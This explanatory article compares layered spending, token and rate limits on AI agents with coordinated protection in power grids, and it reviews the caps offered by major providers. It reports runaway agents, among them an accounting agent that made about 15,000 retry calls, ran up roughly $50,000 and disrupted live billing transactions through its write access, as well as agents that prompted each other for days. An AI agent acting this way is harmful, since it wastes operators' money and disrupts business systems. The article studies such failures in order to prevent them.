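# Layered spending, token and rate limits as tripwires for runaway AI agents, with lessons from power-system protection

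## Agent spending and power-system protection: the ideas needed

An AI agent is a program that gives a task to a language model and lets the model work on it over many steps, running commands, searching files or the web, and reading the results. Each step uses computing power that somebody pays for. Usually the agent finishes and stops, but sometimes it repeats a failing step or keeps starting more agents, and the bill grows without producing anything useful. Operators guard against such a runaway by limiting the number of steps, the number of tokens (the units in which models read and write text), the money spent per hour, or the total spent. A company may have several of these limits at once, covering one agent, one team and the whole account, and the order in which they act then matters a good deal.

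Electrical engineers have long faced a version of this problem. A utility must cut off a short circuit fast, but it should avoid blacking out a whole town over one fallen tree. Its engineers therefore arrange fuses, relays and circuit breakers so that the device nearest the damage opens first.

### The agent loop and its bill

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program combines its own instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. For a tool call, the program carries it out, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer. A run is one execution of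 an agent on one task, from the first model call until the agent stops.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for its agent toolkit, has a small example. A user asks for a fix to some failing tests. On the first turn the model runs the tests and gets three failures. On the second it reads two files. On the third it edits one of them and runs the tests again, and they pass. The fourth turn is a sentence of text reporting the fix. (Anthropic calls each round trip a turn. OpenAI uses the word for the whole exchange, which can hold hundreds of tool calls, so the narrower sense is the handier one for counting costs.)

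Software converts text into tokens before a model processes it. Each token is an integer that points to an entry in the model's vocabulary, typically a word or a piece of one. Providers charge for both input and output tokens.

The same input is billed again at every turn because the model keeps no memory of the previous call, so the program has to resend the history each time. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes the same arrangement for its Copilot agent, in which every call includes the instructions, the user's message and all earlier tool calls and results. OpenAI lets a request refer to an earlier response, but according to Bolin, Codex does not use this option, mainly so that each request is self-contained.

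In an invented but plausible example, the opening prompt is 10,000 tokens long and each turn adds 2,000. The first call sends 10,000 tokens, the second 12,000 and the twentieth 48,000. Together, the twenty calls send 580,000 tokens, about twelve times the length of the final prompt.

Providers limit this with prompt caching, which reuses the computation for the unchanged part of the prompt. With caching, Bolin writes, the cost of running the model grows in proportion to the length of the conversation rather than to its square. But the match has to be exact from the first token on. Changing the list of tools during a run breaks the match, and the next call must then process the whole history again. Agents also compact their history when it gets too long, replacing older messages with a summary. This shortens later prompts but may drop an early instruction.

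An agent can start other agents with an ordinary tool call. In Anthropic's toolkit, the new agent, called a subagent, begins with a fresh conversation and returns only its final response. This keeps the parent's history short, but the subagent runs its own loop, and its growing history is billed too. A run can therefore be a tree of loops. The toolkit lets a developer cap the number of tool-using turns and the dollars spent, and subagents' spending counts toward the dollar cap. Both caps are off by default, and without them the loop continues until the model ends it.

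### Faults, relays and breakers

NEI Electric Power Engineering's *System Protection*, an appendix to a report on the December 2008 ice storm, compares a local power network to a tree. Lines radiate from a single substation. Each main line, or feeder, splits into branches called laterals, which split again to reach individual customers. In this layout, called radial, power reaches a branch by only one path, so any current the branch draws also passes through the feeder and the substation. Agent spending is usually structured the same way, so a dollar that one run spends also counts against the team's budget and the account's.

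A fault is an abnormal path for the current, most often a short circuit. Lightning, a falling tree or a squirrel can cause one. The current rises to many times its normal level. If nothing interrupts it, it can destroy transformers and melt conductors, according to IEEE's *Power System Protection*.

Interrupting a fault current takes a relay and a breaker. The relay measures the current, compares it with a setting, and signals the breaker to open the circuit. Stolp (2023) calls relays "the brains" in *ECE 3600 Protection*, a set of university course notes. A large breaker without a relay stays closed through any fault. A fuse does both jobs with a strip of metal that melts. The relay's setting, called the pickup, is the lowest current at which the relay starts timing toward a trip. For an agent limit, the plainer term is trip point, the rate or total at which the limit begins to act.

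A feeder might have one breaker where it leaves the substation and another at the start of a branch. If a tree falls on the branch, the fault current flows through both breakers, and both their relays detect it. If both tripped at once, every customer on the feeder would lose power because of one tree. Engineers avoid this by giving the upstream relay a slightly longer delay. The branch breaker opens first, and the current drops before the upstream relay's delay ends. If the branch breaker sticks, the delay runs out and the feeder breaker opens.

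Selectivity means that the limit closest to the trouble acts first and everything else keeps running. GE's *Distribution System Feeder Overcurrent Protection* describes it as operating the fewest possible devices and interrupting service to the fewest possible customers. In the example above, the branch breaker is the primary protection for the branch, and the feeder breaker is its backup. PAC Basics' *Introduction to Basic Overcurrent Protection and Coordination Study* cites an IEEE definition that requires backup to operate independently of specified components in the primary system. Two relays that signal the same breaker don't help if that breaker jams.

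Even when backup protection works, the upstream breaker cuts power to more homes than the downstream device would have. Rural Utilities Service's *Design Guide for Sectionalizing Distribution Lines* (2012), written for rural electric cooperatives in the United States, says that any protective device sacrifices the customers beyond it for the sake of everybody else. Similarly, a limit on one agent run stops one task, while a limit on the account stops every task in the company, including the ones that were going well.

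A device can also trip when nothing is wrong, which is called a nuisance trip. For example, Anthropic notes that a cap of two tool-using turns would have stopped the test-fixing agent above just before the edit, so the operator would have paid for the diagnosis without getting the fix.

Engineers therefore judge protection by two aims. Dependability is the degree of certainty that a relay will operate when it should, and security is the degree of certainty that it will not operate when it should not. Security in this sense is unrelated to hacking, and even power engineers use the term inconsistently. The Rural Utilities Service guide says *lower* settings improve security because they catch weaker faults, which most engineers would call dependability. The two aims conflict because raising the pickup makes nuisance trips rarer but may leave a weak fault undetected, while lowering it does the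 reverse.

Dependability is easier to achieve than security, according to NEI Electric Power Engineering, since a utility can install a second relay. For security, the appendix's advice includes avoiding overly complicated schemes. The record of the North American grid fits this. Regulators there collect reports of misoperations, which include protection that fails to act or acts late as well as protection that acts wrongly (Teafatiller, *ReliabilityFirst 2024 Misoperation Performance and Improvement Opportunities*). Yet unnecessary trips were by far the largest group in the reports that Sticht (2021) reviewed in *Investigation of Misoperations on the North American BPS*, and incorrect settings were the leading cause of misoperations. The 1965 blackout, which left about 30 million people without electricity, began when a badly set relay tripped a line.

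These counts do not measure harm, so they do not prove that false trips do more harm than missed faults. They are still a reason for caution about adding many agent limits. Each additional limit is another chance to catch a runaway agent but also another chance to stop good work, and anyone adding limits after a shocking bill is likely to think only about catching runaways.

### The two systems side by side

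Drawn as two lines of text, with the protection for each level in brackets, the systems look like this:

```
substation [main breaker]  -> feeder [breaker]    -> branch [fuse or breaker] -> fault
account    [account limit] -> team   [team limit] -> run    [run limit]       -> runaway
```

The supply comes from the left and the trouble starts on the right. Selectivity means that the rightmost bracket acts first.

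| Power line | Agent spending |
|---|---|
| Current | Spending rate, in tokens or money per unit of time |
| Normal load | Healthy work |
| Fault | Runaway: a run that keeps consuming without progress to justify the cost |
| Relay | The meter, and the rule that compares its reading with a limit |
| Pickup | Trip point |
| Breaker opening | Refusal of further model or tool calls |
| Breaker upstream | Team or account limit |

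The refusal in the sixth row can come from the program that runs the loop, the model provider, or a gateway. A gateway is a service that the agent's calls must pass through and that can count and block them.

This mapping is inferred from what each field has written about its own practice. It is not an established method, and no engineering standard for agent budgets supports it. Others already use parts of it. *Agent Circuit Breakers* (tianpan.co, 2026) likens an agent's step budget to a fuse, and software engineers have long used "circuit breaker" for code that stops calling a failing service. Coordination, which means arranging several devices so that they act in the right order, is harder to borrow.

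Unlike a relay, a daily budget counts all spending until it resets, so every call, healthy or not, brings it closer to tripping. Current below the pickup does not start a relay's timer, so a feeder that has carried a heavy but normal load all morning is no closer to tripping at noon.

Suppose each run may spend $50 and the team may spend $500 a day. If a runaway agent starts at 9 a.m., it hits its own $50 limit first, and the team's other agents keep working. If the same runaway starts at 4 p.m., after the team has spent $480 on legitimate work, it uses up the team's last $20 before reaching its own limit, and every agent on the team stops. The limits lose their selectivity as the team's budget runs down, even though nobody has changed a setting.

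This contrast has exceptions, because earlier current affects some electrical devices. A fuse holds heat, and under the Rural Utilities Service guide engineers allow for the current it was already carrying and for the heat that builds up when a breaker opens and recloses several times. But a fuse that survives cools down, whereas a spending total stays until a new budget period starts or an administrator resets it. Limits on the spending rate behave much more like relays, so the electrical comparison is most useful for them and needs more care when applied to limits on total spending.

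### What makes a limit a tripwire

A spending limit caps the loss, and crossing it can be evidence that something has gone wrong. "Tripwire" here means a limit that serves both purposes.

Many limits do only the first. If a team reaches its monthly cap on the 28th, the cause may be a runaway or just a busy month, and the cap doesn't show which run to look at. Microsoft argues in a post about its TokenOps cost-control system that such a cap cannot stop a runaway, because it acts on a total known only after the overspending run has ended. That is a fair criticism of caps that wait for a monthly tally, but not of all caps, since Anthropic's dollar cap acts while the run is still going.

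Crossing a limit is stronger evidence of a runaway when fewer healthy runs cross it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that five of 1,000 runs are runaways. A $5 limit stops all five, along with 95 expensive but healthy runs. Only one trip in twenty is a runaway, so whoever reads the alerts will soon stop reading them. A $20 limit stops the same five runaways and only three healthy runs, so five of the eight trips are runaways. Crossing the $20 limit is therefore better evidence, but each runaway can spend four times as much before the limit stops it.

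The evidence can also come too late to be much use. According to a post on tianpan.co, "too many steps" is a lagging indicator, because after fifty steps without progress the money is already spent. The post also describes how teams tend to double the step budget when a hard but legitimate task reaches it. This lets the task finish, but it also gives the next runaway agent twice as many steps.

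## How agents run away and how fast the cost grows

Doubling a step budget can raise the cost of a runaway agent by very different amounts, depending on how the cost grows from step to step. If every step costs the same, the agent spends twice as much. If it resends a growing history at every step, it spends nearly four times as much. If agents keep starting more agents, a single extra round can triple the bill.

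### Retry loops

An agent calls a tool, gets an error and tries again. Often that is the right thing to do, because many errors are temporary. It becomes a runaway when the error is permanent and nothing limits the retries. Some agents simply have no retry limit, according to PolicyLayer's *Runaway Tool Loops*, and others take their instructions to mean "keep trying until it works". (PolicyLayer sells software that limits agents' tool calls, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.)

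If one attempt costs *c* dollars and the agent makes *r* attempts a minute, then *t* minutes of retrying cost *c* × *r* × *t* dollars. The cost grows linearly, at *c* × *r* dollars a minute. An agent that retries a two-cent call once a minute wastes $28.80 a day, while one that retries it ten times a second wastes $17,280.

An accounting agent at a global financial-services provider made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour, at a cost of about $50,000, with no attacker involved. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report on what staff at Google Cloud's security arm saw in the field, describes the case, and Churchill (2026) retells it in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. The agent was reconciling anomalies in a ledger when it came across a corrupted null value (a null marks missing data). The formatting tool it called to handle the record failed, and the agent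 tried over and over to correct the record. Because it had direct write access to the billing databases, it also disrupted live business transactions.

The company remains anonymous, but the case is better sourced than most stories of this kind because a security firm that investigates incidents published it directly. Pogorelec (2026) covered the bill under the headline *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*.

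On these figures, the agent averaged about 250 calls a minute at $3.33 each, or $830 a minute. A model call that costs over three dollars usually takes much longer than a quarter of a second, so the agent was probably making many calls at once. Churchill suggests that a cap on the call rate could have stopped it at around the 200th call. At the average pace and price, it would have reached that point in 48 seconds and still spent about $670, rather than $50,000.

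### Growing context

The cost of a retry loop grows faster than the number of attempts if each failed attempt stays in the agent's history, because every new attempt then includes a charge for rereading all the earlier failures. The same happens in any long run, even when the agent is working properly.

Let *S* be the number of tokens in the opening prompt and *g* the number that each turn adds. The first call reads *S* tokens, the second reads *S* + *g*, and the *n*th reads *S* + (*n* − 1)*g*. Adding them up gives the total input for *n* turns:

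```
total input tokens = nS + g · n(n − 1)/2
```

The first term grows in proportion to the number of turns, and the second grows roughly with the square of that number. If the opening prompt is 20,000 tokens and each turn adds 2,000, an agent that runs for 50 turns reads 50 × 20,000 = 1 million tokens for the opening prompt and 2,000 × 1,225 = 2.45 million for the added history, or 3.45 million in all. Over 400 turns, it reads 8 million and 159.6 million, or 167.6 million. A run with eight times as many turns therefore reads almost 49 times as many tokens.

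Prompt caching makes resending tokens cheaper but doesn't change the basic pattern of cost growth. Suppose a provider charges $3 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million for tokens it can reuse from the previous call. With perfect caching, the agent pays the full price the first time it sends a token and the reduced price each time it resends it.

| Turns | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with perfect caching |
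|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.45 million | $10.35 | $1.35 |
| 100 | 11.9 million | $35.70 | $4.16 |
| 200 | 43.8 million | $131.40 | $14.27 |
| 400 | 167.6 million | $502.80 | $52.49 |

Caching cuts the cost of the longest run by about 90 percent, but going from 50 turns to 400 still multiplies the bill by 39. If the provider charges anything for cached tokens, the customer pays that small charge on the whole history at every turn. Bolin's point that caching makes growth linear is about the computation needed to run the model, not the customer's bill.

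With caching, the 400th call in this example costs about 25 cents. If the start of the prompt changes just before that call, the cache no longer matches and the call costs $2.45.

By the 400th turn the prompt is 818,000 tokens long, and many agents would have compacted their history well before then. If the agent compacts the prompt to 20,000 tokens whenever it reaches 200,000, it reads about 42 million tokens over the 400 turns instead of 167.6 million, excluding the cost of writing the summaries. Over a long run, the cost then grows linearly again, though fairly steeply.

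Compaction can itself trap an agent in a loop. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), a catalogue of cases in which agents overspent, lists two reports of this in Anthropic's Claude Code. One user spent $235 in four days this way. At least ten other reports on the project described the same symptoms.

The formula also assumes that every turn adds the same amount, but one bad turn can add far more. Khan describes a single image that, when converted to text, overflowed a model's context 31-fold. In another case, a component that summarised an agent's activity sent up to 2 million tokens in one call. A step limit doesn't help in either case, because each counts as one step.

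### Delegation to more and more agents

When an agent starts other agents and those start more, the number of agents grows by multiplication. If every agent starts *b* more, then after *d* further generations the total is

```
1 + b + b² + ... + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1)
```

If each agent starts three more, successive generations have 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 and 243 members. That makes 364 agents in total, two thirds of them in the last generation. One more generation would bring the total to 1,093. If a generation takes two minutes, an operator who responds two minutes late faces about three times as many agents.

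Each of those agents may look normal. If all 364 run for 50 turns with the prompts described above, they read about 1.26 billion tokens, which costs around $3,770 without caching, but no single agent spends more than $10.35. A $20 limit on each agent would therefore never trip, whereas a limit on the original run would, as long as it includes the descendants' spending, as the dollar cap in Anthropic's toolkit does.

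Growth like this can't last long because it runs into a ceiling, such as the provider's rate limit for the whole account. The agents then wait in a queue and spend at the maximum rate the account allows. Every other agent in the company shares that queue, so healthy work slows down or fails too.

This tree is an illustration, not a recorded incident. Khan lists eleven entries under delegation, but the problem there is a race in which parallel agents each pass a check on a shared budget before any of them has recorded its spending. That takes only a few agents. An agent with cloud credentials can also start machines and run up charges that token counts don't include, as in the DN42 incident that InfoQ (2026) examines.

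### Runs that only the model can end

If the operator has set no limit, a run goes on until the model returns a final answer.

That works well when the task has a clear finish, such as a set of tests that pass. With a vague goal like "research this market thoroughly", the model may never treat any result as good enough. PolicyLayer lists this as a common type of loop. In another, one agent writes something and a second criticises it. Both follow their instructions, but the critic finds a new flaw in each revision, so the writer keeps revising.

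This cause has no growth law of its own. It determines how many turns there are, and the other laws determine how much those turns cost. If a healthy agent has a 5 percent chance of finishing at each turn, it takes 20 turns on average, but about 6 runs in 1,000 go beyond 100 turns even though nothing is wrong. With the prompts used above, a run of exactly 20 turns reads 780,000 tokens, but the average over all runs is 1.16 million because the long runs read so many more. A stuck agent has no chance of finishing, so its runs have no finite average length.

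A stuck agent is hard to tell from a healthy one from the outside for quite a while. At turn 60, a run could be stuck, or it could be one of the roughly 5 percent of healthy runs that last that long.

The best-known story about runaway agents is of this kind. In PolicyLayer's version, four agents were doing market research in November 2025. The Analyzer produced material, and the Verifier kept asking for more analysis. This went on for eleven days and cost $47,000. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026), which proposes formal resource limits for agents, opens with the story and presents it as fact.

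PolicyLayer looked for a corporate victim or a conventional post-mortem of the $47,000 incident and found neither. It also noticed that several first-person posts about the incident appear to share an original author. RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* credits an engineer, Teja Kusireddy, with publishing the full story. The details also vary. Ye and Tan describe two agents asking each other for clarification, and say the team found out from the invoice, while RapidFlow says it found out from a dashboard. Carpenter (2026), in *How an AI Agent Ran Up a $47,000 Bill in 11 Days*, describes four agents in a retry loop.

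PolicyLayer also lists four weeks of spending ($127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400) on the way to the final total, but the loop reportedly lasted only eleven days. Perhaps the first figures come from before it began. PolicyLayer thinks the $47,000 is probably genuine, and it may well be, since agents can certainly keep prompting each other like this. But the many articles that repeat the story seem to go back to one person, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

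### What Khan's catalogue can show

Khan's catalogue offers stronger evidence because every entry points to a public report. It covers 21 open-source agent projects on GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs. Khan chose projects with at least 1,000 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark) that either had a setting for costs or token limits, or had a report whose title mentioned overspending. Khan then searched their bug reports for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of 167 candidates.

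Of these, 63 are what Khan calls confirmed incidents, in which a user described an overrun that others could reproduce. In another 28, a project's maintainers acknowledged that a budget control was missing or broken. Fourteen are requests for such a control, and five are borderline. Khan also sorted all 110 entries by cause, not just the 63 confirmed incidents.

| Cause | Entries | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
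| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Costs that users could not properly see | 22 | 9 |
| Growing context | 13 | 7 |
| Growing storage | 13 | 5 |
| No budget control in the framework | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to several agents | 11 | 6 |
| Provider settings that the framework silently dropped | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media that inflated the cost | 6 | 2 |

To test the sorting, a second person labelled the entries without seeing the first set of labels. Khan measured agreement between the two sets with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was strong (0.837) for the type of entry, such as a bug or a feature request, but moderate (0.44) for the cause, so Khan calls the eight causes exploratory.

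The weak agreement is not surprising, because three of the eight causes, with 40 entries in total, describe a missing or faulty control rather than something that makes an agent spend. An agent that retries forever in a framework with no budget setting fits two rows of the table equally well. Retry loops have the most entries, but the table is weak evidence on whether growing context is more common than delegation.

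Even the figure of 63 is less certain than it looks, because Khan arrived at it through an editorial grouping separate from the labels that had strong agreement. Under those labels, 82 of the 110 entries count as bug reports. Khan also warns that the line between an incident and a feature request depends on convention.

The documented losses, which include a $235 Claude Code bill, are mostly modest, and one user's unintended spending of about $2,150 accounts for most of the total. These are minimum figures because they come from people who chose to post about their bills, and a bank that lost $50,000 would probably not report it on GitHub.

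This evidence doesn't show how often agents overspend in general, because Khan picked projects partly for their signs of budget trouble. As a partial check, Khan also examined 20 popular agent projects selected without regard to budget problems, and found qualifying reports in 12. Only one person coded that sample, and 12 out of 20 is a share of projects, not of runs. Still, the result strengthens the narrower conclusion that the same kinds of failure recur in software that different people wrote independently.

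Khan adds that no case in the catalogue shows anyone preventing an overrun before a user had paid for it. However, the search would probably have missed such cases, because people seldom file bug reports about charges they avoided.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a second catalogue, has a similar weakness. It counts 137 incidents in which agents did real-world damage, but the number classed as financial harm is 19 in the text and 10 in the chart. That category also mixes runaway bills with losses by trading agents. On either count, deleted data and code are far more common in the catalogue than lost money.

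### Slow leaks and fast growth

Money can also be wasted without any dramatic failure. An executive named Jenkins told Fortune (2026) about a token wallet that automatically added $1,000 whenever it was empty, which he didn't think much about until he saw the total. He blamed much of the waste on the choice of model and on conversations that drifted off course. Without the automatic refill, the wallet would have acted as a crude limit on total spending.

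The Claude Code user who lost $235 in four days spent about $2.45 an hour. The accounting agent spent at least $50,000 an hour, about 20,000 times as much. It is hard to find one spending limit that suits both.

If an operator limited the spending rate to $10 an hour, the accounting agent would exceed the limit within a second or so, but the Claude Code loop would never reach it and could run for months.

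A $100 limit on total spending would stop the Claude Code loop after about 41 hours. It would also stop the accounting agent, after about seven seconds, if software checked the limit before every call. But if the limit relied on a bill that updates every five minutes, the accounting agent could spend around $4,000 more before the limit took effect. The same delay would add 20 cents to the cost of the Claude Code loop. A limit on total spending therefore works for a slow runaway even when spending data is delayed, but a fast one calls for a limit on the rate of spending or for data that updates quickly enough.

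Growing context falls awkwardly in between. In the 400-turn example, the agent reads 41 times as many tokens in its last call as in its first. An agent that makes calls at a constant pace could start well under a limit on tokens per minute and cross it hours later without changing its behaviour. A healthy agent on a long task would cross it too.

When agents delegate to other agents, the operator can count the new agents before they spend anything. If each agent starts three more, a cap of 40 agents per task leaves room for the first agent and three further generations (1 + 3 + 9 + 27). The cap would block all 81 agents of the next generation before their first model call, whereas a dollar limit would take effect only after they had started spending.

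## What each limit measures and when it can refuse

Most limits count tokens or money rather than agents, and the exact amount is known only after a call finishes. Some limits are updated with that amount immediately, others minutes or weeks later. This table lists the limits in order from nearest the agent to furthest away.

| Limit | What it counts | When it checks | Meter delay | What it does | When it resets |
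|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output cap | Output tokens in one call | During the call | None | Cuts the answer short | Every call |
| Step or turn cap | Steps in one run | Before the next step | None | Ends the run | Every run |
| Run budget | Tokens or dollars in one run | Before or after each call | None, or one call | Ends the run | Every run |
| Rate limit at a gateway or provider | Requests or tokens per minute | Before and during a call | Almost none | Refuses for a while | Continuously |
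| Project or workspace cap | Dollars in a month | Before a call, against past spending | Short, seldom stated | Refuses | Monthly |
| Account cap | Dollars in a month | Before a call, against past spending | Short, seldom stated | Refuses | Monthly |
| Cloud spending cap | Dollars in a month, often estimated | Against past spending | Minutes, where stated | Pauses a service or project | Usually monthly |
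| Payment-card limit | Charges to the card | When the provider charges it | Up to a billing period | Declines the charge | On the card's own schedule |

### Limits inside a run

The provider enforces the output cap while it generates the answer, so a faulty agent program cannot bypass it. According to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors*, OpenAI's cap covers reasoning tokens as well as visible text. At a hypothetical price of $15 per million output tokens, a cap of 4,000 tokens limits the output cost of each call to six cents. The cap does not limit the cost of input or the number of calls, so an agent could still make 10,000 of them.

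A step cap limits the number of calls but not their cost. In the growing-context example, a cap of 400 turns would allow $502.80 of spending without caching.

A run budget measures cost directly. For each call, the program multiplies the input and output tokens by their prices and adds the result to a running total. The provider reports those token counts with its response, so the simplest budget updates the total after each call and refuses the next one once the total has reached the limit. The last call can therefore take the total past the limit, but if the agent makes one call at a time, the overshoot is less than the price of that call.

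Running agents in parallel makes the overshoot larger. Suppose the 243 agents in the last generation of the delegation example share one budget, and each is making its 50th call when the money runs out. Each call reads 118,000 tokens, which costs about 35 cents without caching, so together the calls can exceed the budget by $86.

Where the program keeps the total also matters. Microsoft found this while testing TokenOps with a research agent that passed its findings to a summarising agent. The two agents shared a $2 budget but ran as separate processes, and each kept its own count from zero, so together they could have spent $4 without failing a check. Microsoft's engineers fixed the bug by moving the count into one ledger that both agents read and update.

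A strict check of a shared ledger adds delay because it requires a network request before every call. By default, TokenOps avoids this delay by reading a local copy of the total and updating the shared one just after the call. For a moment, one agent can therefore act on a total that leaves out what another has just spent.

### Rate limits at gateways and providers

A gateway typically counts by request, key, user or team. Microsoft criticizes products such as LiteLLM, Portkey and Cloudflare AI Gateway for not counting by run, since a run may use several keys and providers. Microsoft is promoting its own alternative, but the criticism applies to any gateway that receives requests without a run label. LiteLLM's team budgets can stop a loop as long as all its calls use the team's key. An operator can therefore get fairly close to a run budget by giving each agent its own key with its own budget.

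Model providers also limit the rate of use. Anthropic's *Rate limits* gives separate allowances for requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute. For Claude Fable 5.2, the lowest standard allowances are 4,000 requests, 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens. Each allowance works as a token bucket, which refills continuously instead of resetting each minute. Anthropic estimates a request's input when it arrives, corrects the estimate during the request, and counts output as the model produces it, so usage is measured with almost no delay.

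Anthropic and OpenAI treat the output cap differently in their token rate limits. Anthropic counts only the tokens the model generates, so a high cap doesn't use up any of the limit. OpenAI warns that setting the cap higher than necessary can contribute to a token-rate error.

Anthropic's input limit generally excludes tokens read from the provider's cache, although the customer still pays for them. In the 400-turn example with perfect caching, the agent reads 167.6 million input tokens, of which only 818,000 are new. The limit counts only the new tokens, but the cached tokens account for about $50 of the $52.49 bill. The agent doesn't get closer to the limit as its history grows, because each turn adds the same 2,000 new tokens.

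A request over the limit gets a 429 error, usually with the number of seconds to wait. A correctly written program waits and tries again, so the limit slows a runaway agent but doesn't stop it, and the agent can continue at the permitted rate for weeks.

Anthropic also limits how fast usage of a model can grow. Each minute, an organisation may go one step above its recent peak, up to its ordinary rate limit. This can hold back agents that keep starting more agents, even before they reach the ordinary limit. It can also refuse a healthy overnight job that starts everything at once, and Anthropic advises customers to start such jobs slowly.

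### Monthly caps on projects and accounts

Caps on total spending are the layer above the rate limits. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes hard limits for a whole organisation and for a single project, and OpenAI also has one for an individual API key. When tracked spending reaches a limit, further requests fail until the next month or until somebody raises the limit. OpenAI says enforcement isn't instantaneous and recorded spending can go slightly over the limit, but it gives no figure for the delay or the excess.

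Other limits can produce a similar failure. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* distinguishes between the customer's own spend limit, the monthly usage limit that OpenAI assigns, and the prepaid credit balance. Each has its own error code and remedy, so raising a project's spend limit won't help if the organisation has run out of credit.

Anthropic also caps monthly spending, at $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for its three standard tiers. Customers on custom terms have no monthly cap. Customers can set lower limits for their organisation and for each workspace (a division of an account).

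Both providers move customers to higher tiers as their usage history grows. That suits a growing business, but it makes the assigned cap a poor backup limit. When a company moves from Anthropic's middle tier to its highest, its backup limit rises from $1,000 to $200,000 without anyone deciding that the company could afford a $200,000 accident. A limit that the company sets itself can stay the same when its tier changes.

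Anthropic warns that a limit on the default workspace might also fail to count or stop use from its web console, its hosted agents, or some people signed in to Claude Code. The organisation's limit covers all of these.

Anthropic returns a 429 error both for a brief rate limit and for a tier cap that may last until the first of next month. The tier-cap error doesn't include a waiting time, and a more detailed code identifies it. A program that checks only for the 429 will keep retrying after it reaches the cap, and every attempt will fail. A limit set by the customer normally produces a 400 error instead. OpenAI counts failed requests towards its per-minute limits, so repeated retries can prolong a temporary refusal.

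### Cloud caps and the payment card

An agent can also spend money on servers, databases and other cloud services. Until recently, the big cloud companies mostly offered budgets that sent warnings. Google and Amazon both launched firmer controls in 2026.

Google began with its Gemini models, announcing monthly spending caps for individual projects in March (Stephen and Babar, 2026, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*). These caps take effect about ten minutes late, and the customer pays for any usage during the delay, according to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs*. At the accounting agent's average of $830 a minute, a ten-minute delay would cost $8,300. Google also caps Gemini spending for each billing account.

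*Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) announced the public preview of the broader Spend Caps on 28 July. Each cap covers one service in one project for one calendar month. Caps are available for the Gemini API, Google's agent platform, and two products for running code (Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions). Nambi says the caps on AI services act "within minutes".

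They can act that fast because they generally don't wait for the bill. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains that actual costs usually appear within a day but can take longer, so the cap uses a quick estimate at list prices. The estimate ignores discounts and credits, which protects the budget but can stop healthy work too early. For example, a customer with a 20 percent discount and a $1,000 cap would lose the service after spending about $800.

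When the cap takes effect, Google blocks new requests but lets those already under way finish, and the customer pays for them. Fixed charges, such as storage, continue. Usage and cost data arrive late, which delays the cap, so Google suggests setting it slightly below the true maximum.

Nambi's announcement described a block that stayed until somebody lifted it. According to Google's current documentation, the block also lifts automatically at the start of the next month, so an agent that is still retrying then can start spending again. If a customer lifts the block by hand, perhaps to let one urgent job finish, the cap won't act again that month unless they also raise the amount.

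A spending cap can also stop healthy work if the spending is miscounted. In September 2026 a developer posted *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026) on Google's forum. Gemini had been refusing requests for about 15 hours, although the developer's spending page showed only ¥9,089. One complaint is weak evidence about how often this happens, but it is a reason to check that spending is counted correctly as well as that the cap is set correctly.

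Amazon's cloud division, AWS, launched spend limits on 16 September 2026. Willison (2026), in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, welcomed them but noted that only a limited number of customers had access. When spending reaches the limit, AWS pauses the whole project and stops all its resources, whereas Google's cap applies to a single service. AWS intends the limits mainly for experiments and for production systems that can tolerate a pause. It doesn't publish a figure for the delay.

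The lowest limit AWS allows is $20 or a cautious estimate of what the project is likely to spend, whichever is greater. An operator therefore can't put a $50 limit on a new agent inside a project that normally spends $3,000. The agent needs its own project to have a limit that low, and AWS allows spend limits on up to ten projects.

AWS offers three optional controls that act earlier. About seven days before a project is forecast to reach its limit, AWS stops new resources from launching. At about five days it pauses idle resources, and at about four it pauses the most expensive active ones. Because these controls depend on a forecast, they work better against gradual overspending than against an agent that spends the whole limit in an afternoon. Pausing a custom model with reserved capacity on Amazon's Bedrock service can mean deleting the model's weights.

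The announcement that Willison quotes describes a pause for the rest of the month, while the documentation tells customers to reactivate a project by raising its limit. If they do nothing for 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the project's data.

The payment card is the outermost limit and the least useful. Under a plan that bills afterwards, the customer has already used the service when the provider charges the card, and still owes the money if the bank declines the charge. A card limit works better with prepaid credit, where it can block the next top-up before the agent spends it. Khan also describes wallets for agents that return the code 402, "Payment Required", once empty. They refuse later requests but can't stop one already in progress.

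### Alerts that look like limits

A form with a box labelled "monthly budget" may set either a hard limit or an alert, and the difference is easy to miss.

| Provider | Stops requests or services | Only sends a notice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hard limit on an organisation, project or key | Spend alert |
| Anthropic | Tier cap; the customer's own organisation or workspace limit | – |
| Google Cloud | Spend cap | Alerts-only budget |
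| AWS | Spend limit | Ordinary cost budget |

OpenAI's organisation and project limits block requests only if the customer enters an amount and also turns on "Enforce a hard limit". OpenAI's *Rate limits and spend with Terraform*, a guide for teams that manage their settings through code, sets up an alert and states that the alert won't stop requests, so a team could follow every step correctly and still have no cap.

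Google Cloud's *Create, edit, or delete budgets and budget alerts* covers the older kind of budget, which can apply to an entire billing account. These budgets send emails, though customers can connect them to software that responds automatically. Ordinary AWS cost budgets also alert customers when spending passes the chosen amount. If a customer writes a script to shut something down when the alert arrives, the script becomes the limit, and it runs late because the billing data is delayed.

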